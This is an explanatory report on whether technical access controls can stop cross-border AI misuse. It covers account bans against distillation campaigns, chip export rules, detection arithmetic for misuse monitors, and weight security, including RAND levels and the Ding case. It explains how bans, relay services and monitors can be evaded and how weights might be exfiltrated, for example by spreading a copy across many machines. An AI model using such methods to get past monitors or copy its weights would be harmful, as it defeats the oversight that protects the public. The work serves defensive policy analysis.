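# Can technical access controls stop AI misuse that crosses borders?

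## The three routes and where each can be blocked

AI access controls are technical checks that allow or refuse use of an AI system, or of the equipment behind it, based on the user, the location or the request. AI companies, chip makers and governments use them to keep advanced AI from groups such as customers in countries a company does not serve, foreign armed forces, fraudsters and competitors. Borders make these checks harder. A user in one country may send requests through a second to a model that a company from a third runs on hardware in a fourth, and each state has authority over only part of that chain.

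Someone who wants advanced AI for a forbidden purpose has three routes to it: an account on a provider's service, computing power to train or run a model, or a copy of an existing model.

### How a model is made, run and copied

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first and most computing-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Each later use of the finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes only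 a tiny fraction of the computing power that training needed, so anyone who obtains a copy of the weights benefits from the developer's spending without having paid for it.

Many developers therefore keep the weights private. Customers use the model through a website, an app, or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model on the provider's servers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

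The chips often belong to yet another party. Cloud computing means renting computing power in another company's data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI developers rely on it because data centres are expensive to build and cheaper to run at large scale. Customers work over a network and never need to enter the country where the chips are.

Distillation can transfer some of a closed model's ability without anyone obtaining its weights. It means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a developer with only an account can also distill a competitor's model. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Distillation alone cannot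 push the best models further, because it needs a better model to copy.

### Accounts, chips and copied files

The account is the simplest route. In February 2026, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published by Claude's US developer Anthropic, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The provider operates the control on this route, because every request passes through its systems. It can examine what customers ask and the frequency and timing of their requests, and it holds their payment details and network addresses. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns by comparing network addresses and request metadata, and that one campaign also showed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A provider can close an account at any moment, which ends service through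 it, but the customer keeps the answers already received and can try to open another account.

A provider mostly cannot see how its model's answers are used. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that API providers can enforce consistent rules and monitor usage but have a narrow view of actual downstream uses. For example, a provider can see a request for a persuasive letter but not who receives the letter.

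Chips are physical objects, which makes them much easier to withhold than data, algorithms or trained models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) draw this contrast in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and call the property excludability. A company that wants chips it may not import broadly has two options. It can buy them through someone else. This is diversion, the movement of exported goods to a destination or user that the export rules do not allow. Or it can rent them where they are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, has claimed that American chips in data centres outside China fuel the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions, though he named no case in his statement.

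Suppliers keep much more control over chips they rent out than over chips they sell. The seller and the export authority check a sale before the chips ship. After that, the seller ordinarily cannot see who uses the chips or switch them off, unless they have a built-in verification or enforcement mechanism, which researchers have proposed. A data centre that rents out its chips keeps possession of them. Heim and colleagues rate ending a customer's access as highly feasible and note that compute providers, the companies that supply this computing power, already do it widely.

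A compute provider sees much less than the provider of an AI service. It knows the name and billing address the customer gave, the number and type of chips, and the hours of use. It can usually also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, but by design it does not normally inspect the customer's code or data. It can still calculate the most computation a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and by the rental time. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so no single training run in that rental can exceed that amount.

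Compute providers find it harder to establish what type of work a customer is running than how much. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to leave a recognisable trace, with tens of thousands of chips under fairly constant load, regular communication between them and little internet traffic. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained software on technical records from more than 3,000 computing jobs, and it distinguished between AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. That is encouraging, but in most studies of this kind the researchers ran the jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial data centre, and nobody was trying to disguise their work. Even without disguise, a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. As of 2024, a compute provider could not tell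 which model a customer was running, and so could not block a particular model, without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

Nearly all control over the third route, the copied model, comes before a copy gets out. Anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4 and run it in any country. A thief might also take weights that a developer meant to keep. The developer decides whether to publish the weights and how well to guard them. It can open a proprietary model later, as Tse and colleagues observe, but it cannot reverse the release. Once a copy is out, the developer cannot shut it off, monitor its use, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to its source.

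Two smaller controls remain after a model is published. The first is that websites hosting the model can delete it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person will find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The second is access to hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or modify, so they see the risk of misuse of these models concentrated among well-resourced actors. Someone with a copy may still need a chip seller or data centre, which can question them before supplying computing power.

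### The facts a control relies on

An access control meant to follow a border has to rely on facts about the customer, nearly always location, nationality, ownership or purpose. A computer system can detect these only indirectly, through signals that usually accompany them.

| Fact | Signals that stand in for it | What the signals record |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Network address, telephone number, payment card | Where a connection, number or card appears to come from |
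| Nationality | Identity document | Citizenship or residence according to the issuing state |
| Ownership | Company register, statements about the ultimate owner | Who holds the shares on paper |
| Purpose | Content and pattern of requests, type of computing job, the customer's own declaration | What the customer asks for, or claims to be doing |

Location is the easiest to check, and geoblocking uses it to refuse service to people who appear to be in certain countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that accounts used from an unsupported country may be blocked or suspended. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside its supported countries.

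People move, so a person's nationality may differ from the country they are in. A Brazilian engineer in Berlin has a German network address and, quite possibly, a German bank card. Only an identity document, or some other record of who the person is, would show that the engineer is Brazilian.

Ownership became important because location checks missed some customers. Anthropic found that companies from countries it does not serve were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, whose addresses and payments could look ordinary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) responded with a headquarters test, based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule excludes, among others, organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever those organisations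 operate. Applying it requires a provider to trace ownership through layers of shareholding. Banks face the same task, and Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing their "enhanced due diligence" for risky customers, which can go as far as commissioning intelligence reports on a firm's real owners.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify identity and ownership, were first developed by regulators to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes making them compulsory for large computing providers, with records that inspectors could examine, so that access to powerful hardware can be traced and revoked. This depends on reliable documents, and Heim and colleagues caution that customers can falsify much of the personal information that compute providers collect, though they can hardly alter the record of which chips they used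 and for how long.

Purpose is the fact that matters most for preventing harm, but a single request rarely reveals it. Anthropic describes a prompt for expert data analysis that would look harmless from any one customer but became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A relay service, which forwards customers' requests under its own accounts, makes such patterns harder to detect by mixing many customers' requests together. It also hides the other three facts.

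### Whose law applies

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules and enforce them, but enforcement depends on having people or assets within reach. A government can fine a company with offices and bank accounts on its territory, withdraw its licences or prosecute its managers. It usually needs another state's help to act against a user abroad, and that state may see no offence or may not want to help. Governments therefore place duties on intermediaries. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines, which must verify passengers and turn some away, and with banks, which must keep records and stop illicit payments.

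Export law reaches further beyond a state's borders than most other law does. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the main rules. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything located in the country and all items of US origin "wherever located". It also covers many foreign-made goods if controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the most tightly restricted destinations. For some items, any amount is enough. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* also covers certain goods made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of them, so a chip can fall under US rules without ever having been in the United States.

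The law also restricts who may receive controlled items. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which the rules define by most recent citizenship or permanent residence. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled items without a licence.

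Export regulations are a poor fit for two of the three routes. They exclude published information and software, which on its face includes openly released weights. They also developed around items that move from one place to another. BIS advised in 2014 that letting customers use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of that software, and the chip rules that began in 2022 have generally not restricted remote use of the chips. Even where the regulations apply, the state still has to find the goods and somebody it can punish.

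### Who is trying to get in

Ordinary users in blocked countries are students, programmers and office workers who want the same tool as their counterparts elsewhere. They break a provider's terms, and perhaps a local law, but they need not intend harm. Some are paying customers from supported countries who are travelling. OpenAI notes that people who opened an account at home may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country.

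Criminals want AI for purposes such as fraud and hacking. Many of them live in countries where the service is freely available, so a border control doesn't affect them. When a control does block them, they have a financial incentive to work around it. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where people split a large payment into small ones to stay below the reporting threshold.

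State-linked groups have more patience and resources. They can pose as customers, and can also try to steal the weights. Heim and colleagues judge that good commercial security probably stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups.

Accounts are especially valuable to rival developers, who can use them for distillation to build a competing product. It is debatable whether this is misuse. Anthropic says it is, because models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and because companies under Chinese control may have to share what they gain with the state's military and intelligence services. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it identified them itself. The conduct it describes clearly breaches its terms and harms it commercially, but the danger to the public is a prediction.

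Unauthorised access is different from harmful use. A student who reaches a blocked chatbot to correct an essay has gained unauthorised access but harmed nobody, while a fraudster with a verified account in a supported country does harm with authorised access. Checks on location, nationality and ownership can at best identify the student. Identifying the fraudster requires knowing the purpose of the use, which is the only one of the four facts that no document certifies.

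## What blocking can achieve in principle

A ban rarely cuts someone off from AI permanently. The banned user usually opens another account or switches to another model, so the ban only makes them spend more money or time, or accept lower quality. Simple arithmetic and a few published measurements give a rough estimate of these effects.

### What a ban adds to the price of a request

Suppose a replacement account costs c, counting the money, time and trouble of opening it, and lasts n requests before the provider bans it. Spread over those requests, bans add

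c / n

to the price of each one. To take invented figures, an account that costs $20 and lasts 500 requests adds 4 cents a request. Someone who needs ten million requests gets through 20,000 accounts and spends $400,000 on them. Someone who needs ten requests buys one account for $20 and finishes long before any ban.

The provider can raise the cost by banning accounts sooner, which lowers n, or by making them harder to open, which raises c. A large user pays the same under either method, but a small user's cost depends on which one the provider uses.

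| Invented case | Cost of accounts for ten requests | Cost of accounts for ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Account costs $20 and lasts 500 requests | $20 | $400,000 |
| Bans come ten times sooner ($20, 50 requests) | $20 | $4 million |
| Accounts cost ten times more ($200, 500 requests) | $200 | $4 million |

Faster bans don't affect the small user until accounts last fewer than ten requests. Higher fees or more paperwork for each account affect both users, but they also burden honest customers.

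Whether the extra cost deters someone depends on how much a request is worth to them. A spammer who earns half a cent per message will stop if each one costs 4 cents more. A rival developer who wants millions of answers for distillation may be willing to pay even $4 million, because that is small compared with the cost of building a leading model from scratch.

The formula treats c and n as fixed, but in practice they change. Accounts may be cheaper in bulk. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a paper on detecting harmful tasks that users split into innocent-looking requests, says that its defence needs a stable identifier, such as an account, to connect one session with the next, but that repeatedly opening accounts costs money and may create anomalies the platform can detect. If a provider can link accounts, one ban can close many of them, so n falls for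 heavy users as they need more accounts.

### Many answers or a few

Heavy users also run a greater risk of detection, because each request gives the provider another chance to notice them. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from an AI safety group written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, gives the example of a service that answers advanced biology questions. Automated monitors score every request, and human experts read the most suspicious 0.1 per cent. Suppose that any one request from a competent malicious user has only a 5 per cent chance of being among those the experts read. If each request carries the same independent chance p, the chance of detection over k requests is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about 40 per cent for ten requests and 99.4 per cent for a hundred.

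The probability p that a request gets an account banned also determines how long the account lasts. If p is 5 per cent, an account lasts 20 requests on average. In general, the average number of requests n equals 1/p, so if a replacement account costs c, bans add c × p to the price of each request. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 harmful requests can therefore still be useful if the misuse takes enough requests.

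The 99.4 per cent figure assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each request is independent of whether it caught the others. But a user who finds a way of asking that the monitor does not recognise can probably use it again. In the extreme case, where a monitor catches every request from 5 per cent of malicious users and none from the others, sending a hundred requests is no riskier for a user than sending one. Redwood Research proposes using several monitors that differ in design and see different parts of the exchange, so that nobody can easily fool all of them every time. It would test this arrangement by asking biology and AI experts to try to get about 50 harmful requests past it. The result would be better evidence of how well the monitors work than the 99.4 per cent figure.

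The number of attackers also matters. If each determined user has a 99.4 per cent chance of being detected, about one in 170 will get through, so with 200 such users it is more likely than not that at least one will succeed. To limit this risk, the essay proposes closing the service or tightening the monitoring once more than three police investigations are open.

The number of requests a harmful project needs depends on the type of harm. Redwood Research assumes that a small group of non-experts would need at least hundreds of answers to get substantial help with a biological weapon. Cybercrime is different because thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model that is not far better than they are does damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. Redwood estimates that a provider might keep the damage below $100 million if it held criminal use under 100,000 requests. A provider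 could therefore miss many individual requests and still limit the total damage.

Controls that learn from patterns of use are therefore strongest against bulk misuse, such as distillation or automated fraud, and weakest against someone who needs only a few good answers. The essay considers the second case in a footnote, which supposes that 1 to 30 requests would be enough to be dangerous. Its author doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon but allows that this disagreement might be decisive. If each request had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the chance of catching such a user would range from 5 per cent for one request to about 79 per cent for 30, and a user caught on the last request would already have the earlier answers.

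When a few answers are enough to enable misuse, the provider has to decide whether to give them before it answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting a model's output into risk categories and then checking whether the user has the verification required for that category, such as an affiliation with a research institution. A microbiologist and an anonymous customer could then send the same question and get different treatment. This check needs no history of past requests, but it depends entirely on evidence of who the user is, and that evidence is weaker when the user is in another country. The biology service in Redwood Research's example requires a passport, partly to make a second account hard to get and partly so that the FBI can investigate. If the user is abroad, the provider may be unable to verify the passport and the FBI may be unable to reach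 its holder. The only penalty is then a ban, which the user can get around by opening another account.

### The next best model

A user blocked from one AI model switches to the best one still available, so the block removes only the difference in capability between the two. Since nobody can recall published weights, blocking cannot leave a user with less than the best open-weight model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, measured the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model, using an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5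 and GPT-5.5.

The comparison favours open models. It counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would turn four months into nearly eight. The same analysis notes that tests may also overstate the gap, since outside companies that host open models for testing may run them in degraded form.

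An average over all abilities is a poor guide to any particular danger. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked at hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

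The two kinds of test behind that range gave somewhat different results. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier, so its lag on this test exceeded the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such simulations.

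The Institute tested only cyber capabilities and says its results don't support inferences about other capabilities. A lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking is not evidence about biology, for instance. The Institute also says the figure does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

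Other measurements mostly fall within the same range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a model from the previous December and about as capable at cyber tasks as one from February. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months using 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber in October 2026. These tests cover some of the same models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

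A lag measured in months can also hide the fact that the weaker model lacks a capability entirely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run code of the attacker's choosing. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Losing access to the best models would have left someone who needs exactly that result with nothing, but it would have made almost no difference to someone who wants help writing deceptive emails, which much older models can do.

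Such comparisons overstate what a block takes away in one respect. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on sale have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. So a malicious customer chooses between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that does not. The weaker one may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one run of its network attack costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

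The gap is wider for people without much hardware, though this difference also shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less.

### The weakest supplier

When several suppliers offer similar products, one supplier's refusal deprives users only of the difference between its product and the next best one. Epoch AI's May 2026 data give a rough estimate of that difference for open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released two weeks earlier, scored 149.9, a gap well within the margin of error. If Moonshot had kept its model private, users would hardly have noticed. A joint decision by China's developers to keep their models private would matter much more, because users would have to fall back on models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025,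 which scored 140.8.

The number of suppliers has been growing. In November 2025, CAISI noted that many Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that attempts to control how AI spreads become less feasible as developers multiply, and impede good uses along with bad ones. A strict rule in one country may therefore mainly send customers to a supplier in another. Authorities may also lose information if those customers leave a monitored service for a model on a private machine.

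Nuclear weapons are the usual counter-example, because states did limit their spread. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes this partly to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium, and notes that enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Model files have no such bottleneck. Advanced chips come closer to being one, but only for projects that need very many of them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that train leading models.

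Even the weakest supplier sometimes tightens its rules. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners got access at first, in controlled environments. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company delayed the public release by about two weeks to run more security checks. By mid-October, GLM-5.3 was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Z.ai restricted access voluntarily, but a two-week delay is short compared with a lag of several months.

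### Delay, friction and traces

Defenders of access controls can accept most of this and still value the delay they create. Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but reproducing any given level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. So a policy that tries to keep a fixed ability from everyone permanently has to become more and more intrusive while achieving less. She supports limited measures that lengthen the interval, and would use it to prepare, for example by helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure rework their security, or by building the capacity to produce vaccines quickly.

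Four to seven months is enough for some of that work. A software company can use a closed model to look for flaws in its own products before attackers have an open one of equal strength. But half a year is too short to rebuild a hospital's computer systems or a country's vaccine industry. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who complains that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. Even quick repairs carry a risk. In a report of late October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. In such a case, the months of warning help only if software makers use them to get fixes to users faster.

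Toner herself says the interval may be too short, especially if progress is very fast or a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much more dangerous. Not every access control lengthens the interval. Turning away a student in an unsupported country doesn't delay open-weight models, but stopping a rival developer from distilling a closed model might, if distillation helps open models catch up.

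Another argument for blocking is that friction deters people without skill or persistence. In the formula, c is higher for them because a beginner spends days on what an expert does in minutes. A model also helps these people most. In Redwood Research's biology example, the would-be attackers are not top experts and would get stuck without many hours of advice. So a modest obstacle could in principle stop some of those who gain most from getting past it. But people can buy the skill they lack. One capable intermediary can open accounts, or set up an open model, for thousands of customers who could do neither, and getting past the obstacle then costs each customer only the intermediary's fee.

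Attempts to block misuse may also help investigators, even when they fail to prevent it. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, argues that monitoring lets a provider react to the first cases of misuse and limit further ones. Records of refused requests, payments and login times can also be useful months later in investigating a crime. On this view, the 40 per cent chance of noticing a user who makes ten requests is useful even if the provider notices only after answering the tenth. However, the police who need those records may be in another country, and the records will not name a customer who used a relay service.

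### The missing quantities

The arithmetic shows the direction of an effect but rarely its size. If an account costs $2 instead of $20, the large user in the first example pays $40,000 instead of $400,000, and we need a market price to know which figure is closer. An account's lifetime, n, is even harder to observe. Providers can count the requests that banned accounts made, but that count omits accounts they never detected, so it underestimates n.

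Logic alone also cannot establish how many blocked users give up and how many go elsewhere. If 90 out of 100 give up, a block prevents a great deal of use, whether harmful or not. If 90 move to an unmonitored model, the block may leave everyone worse informed and hardly any safer. The effect of existing restrictions on the measured four-month lag of open models is similarly unclear, because companies were already banning accounts and governments were already restricting chips when it was measured. Without those measures, the lag might be two months or still four, and comparing test scores cannot show which.

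## Security analysis and known cases of model theft

Model theft means copying the weights of a model that its developer has kept private. The thief avoids the cost of training and doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a stolen model would cost half a cent or less for each 750 words or so. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together, but the structure of the weights might reveal that.

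### How developers guard the weights

Most people who use a model, including most of the developer's own staff, never need direct access to its weights. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few closely guarded machines, behind an interface that returns answers but doesn't let users read the weights. This is partly why RAND considers weights easier to protect than architecture. An architecture contains much less information, many more engineers need to know it, and any of them can memorize it.

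A few employees still have to handle the file, for example to move a finished model from training into service. Anthropic uses two-party authorisation for this work, so one employee cannot complete a sensitive action until another approves it. It also restricts the software on staff computers and requires a set procedure for changing its systems. With these measures, one stolen password should not be enough to get the weights. Two employees acting together could still take them, and so could an attacker who controlled both their accounts.

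Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent across a network. To calculate with the weights, however, a computer normally has to decrypt them, and whoever controls the computer can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this with processors that have a protected region. The processor sends the developer a signed statement identifying the software it is running. If the software is approved, the developer's system releases the key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside the protected region, where even the machine's administrator cannot read them. The method is most useful when a developer rents machines from a cloud company, whose staff it neither hires nor supervises. It fails if the processor has a serious flaw or if the approved software leaks the weights.

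Staff and suppliers need separate safeguards because they already have legitimate access. A developer can vet employees, log who opens which files and investigate unusual copying. It can also check suppliers' software before installing it, since a tampered update looks trustworthy when it comes from a trusted supplier. These measures slow work and reduce staff goodwill, which is one reason companies differ in how far they take them.

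### How long a model takes to leave

The size of model weights helps the defender, because copying them means moving a lot of data. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it limits how fast data can leave its internal systems, and that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual volumes suggest someone is copying a model.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, the file is 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the time the file needs to leave is

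time = 8 × 10¹² bits / cap in bits per second

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The cap works only if the defender notices the copying before it finishes. If a security team needs 24 hours to notice and respond, the cap has to be below about 93 megabits per second, or below about 13 if the team needs a week. Developers often make compact versions of their models, which take less time to copy. At half a byte per parameter, the same model would take half as long.

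A company that serves many customers cannot set one low cap on all outgoing data. If a million people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens (word fragments) a second and about four bytes a token, the service sends 200 million bytes a second, or a terabyte of legitimate answers every 83 minutes. RAND points out more generally that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

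Caps on individual machines are more promising. If 10,000 machines share that work equally, each sends 20,000 bytes a second. With a cap of twice that rate, one compromised machine would need about 290 days to send the whole file. An attacker who controlled a hundred machines and sent a different part from each would need only three days, so the defender also has to look for small increases across many machines at once.

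In 2025, Anthropic expected that its network limits would "over time" become low enough to make copying the weights undetected very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems. It gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its models. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, since a terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. Preventing that requires physical security and control over what people can plug into a machine.

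### RAND's security levels

RAND's report gave companies and governments a common scale for describing how well a developer protects its weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts: six government security specialists, six from the information security industry, two insider-threat specialists, and 18 current or former employees of leading AI companies. They also drew on academic papers, security reports, official documents and news coverage.

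They used these sources to compile a list of 38 ways an attacker might access a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Some categories cover familiar hacking, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen credentials. Others cover physical entry, bribing or pressuring employees, tampering with suppliers' products, and attacks specific to AI systems. The researchers then estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level for each class. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of the matching class.

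| Security level | Class of attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking services in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
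| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scale depends heavily on expert judgement. The researchers included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, but they accepted some on testimony alone. For instance, several experts told them that certain advanced state methods had worked in practice, although no public evidence existed. Outsiders can't check those entries, which concern the attackers who matter most at levels 4 and 5.

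The feasibility scores are rough, rounded averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. After the first round, the researchers showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, which probably brought the answers closer together than independent estimates would have been. RAND reports that its experts sometimes disagreed significantly and that not all of them supported every conclusion. Level 3 is best understood as a well-informed description of what should stop a criminal syndicate, because nobody has measured how often it does.

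### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic's measures belong to its AI Safety Level 3 standard (ASL-3), which it first applied to a model in May 2025. Anthropic states that the standard's security measures protect model weights against non-state attackers. This target is closest to level 3 on RAND's scale and excludes the state operations of levels 4 and 5. Anthropic set the standard and reported on its own compliance. It said it might change the measures as it learned more, or switch them off for a model that turned out not to need them.

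Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for a model able to fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security once a model reaches its "High" capability threshold. Both frameworks describe the security the company thinks a model should have, and neither is an independent finding that a model has that security.

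In a later report, RAND judges that the measures needed at the lower security levels closely resemble good industry practice, and that most leading developers "might already" have them in place. It does not say the same of the higher levels. In 2024, RAND thought sufficient security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make by default.

The later report applies the scale to algorithmic insights, the discoveries and techniques that improve training. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights, which it describes as harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents. A foreign competitor with enough chips could benefit greatly from them even without the finished model.

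### Known leaks and the Ding case

By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023 while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive attributed that leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Both models apparently leaked through people who had been given them, without anyone breaking into the developer's servers. Two cases are too few to show how most thefts happen, but they show that a developer's own security doesn't protect the copies it gives to others.

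The best-known prosecution concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google in the United States. He took trade secrets about the machines that train and run AI models, but the charges did not concern model weights. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists the secrets as detailed designs for Google's own AI chips, information on systems built from graphics chips, software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom networking component. Ding uploaded the material to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded it to his own computer.

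Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages. At a generous estimate of 100,000 bytes per page, 2,000 pages would total 200 megabytes, one five-thousandth the size of the model in the calculation above. Transferring them under a cap of one megabit per second would take less than half an hour. Limits designed to protect weights would therefore have done little to stop Ding, and Google would have needed to notice which documents he was copying.

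While still at Google, he was also working for himself in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Chinese technology startup, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Zhisuan said in one document that it had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and only needed to copy and upgrade it. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, an intern used his identification card at Google to make him appear to be in the office.

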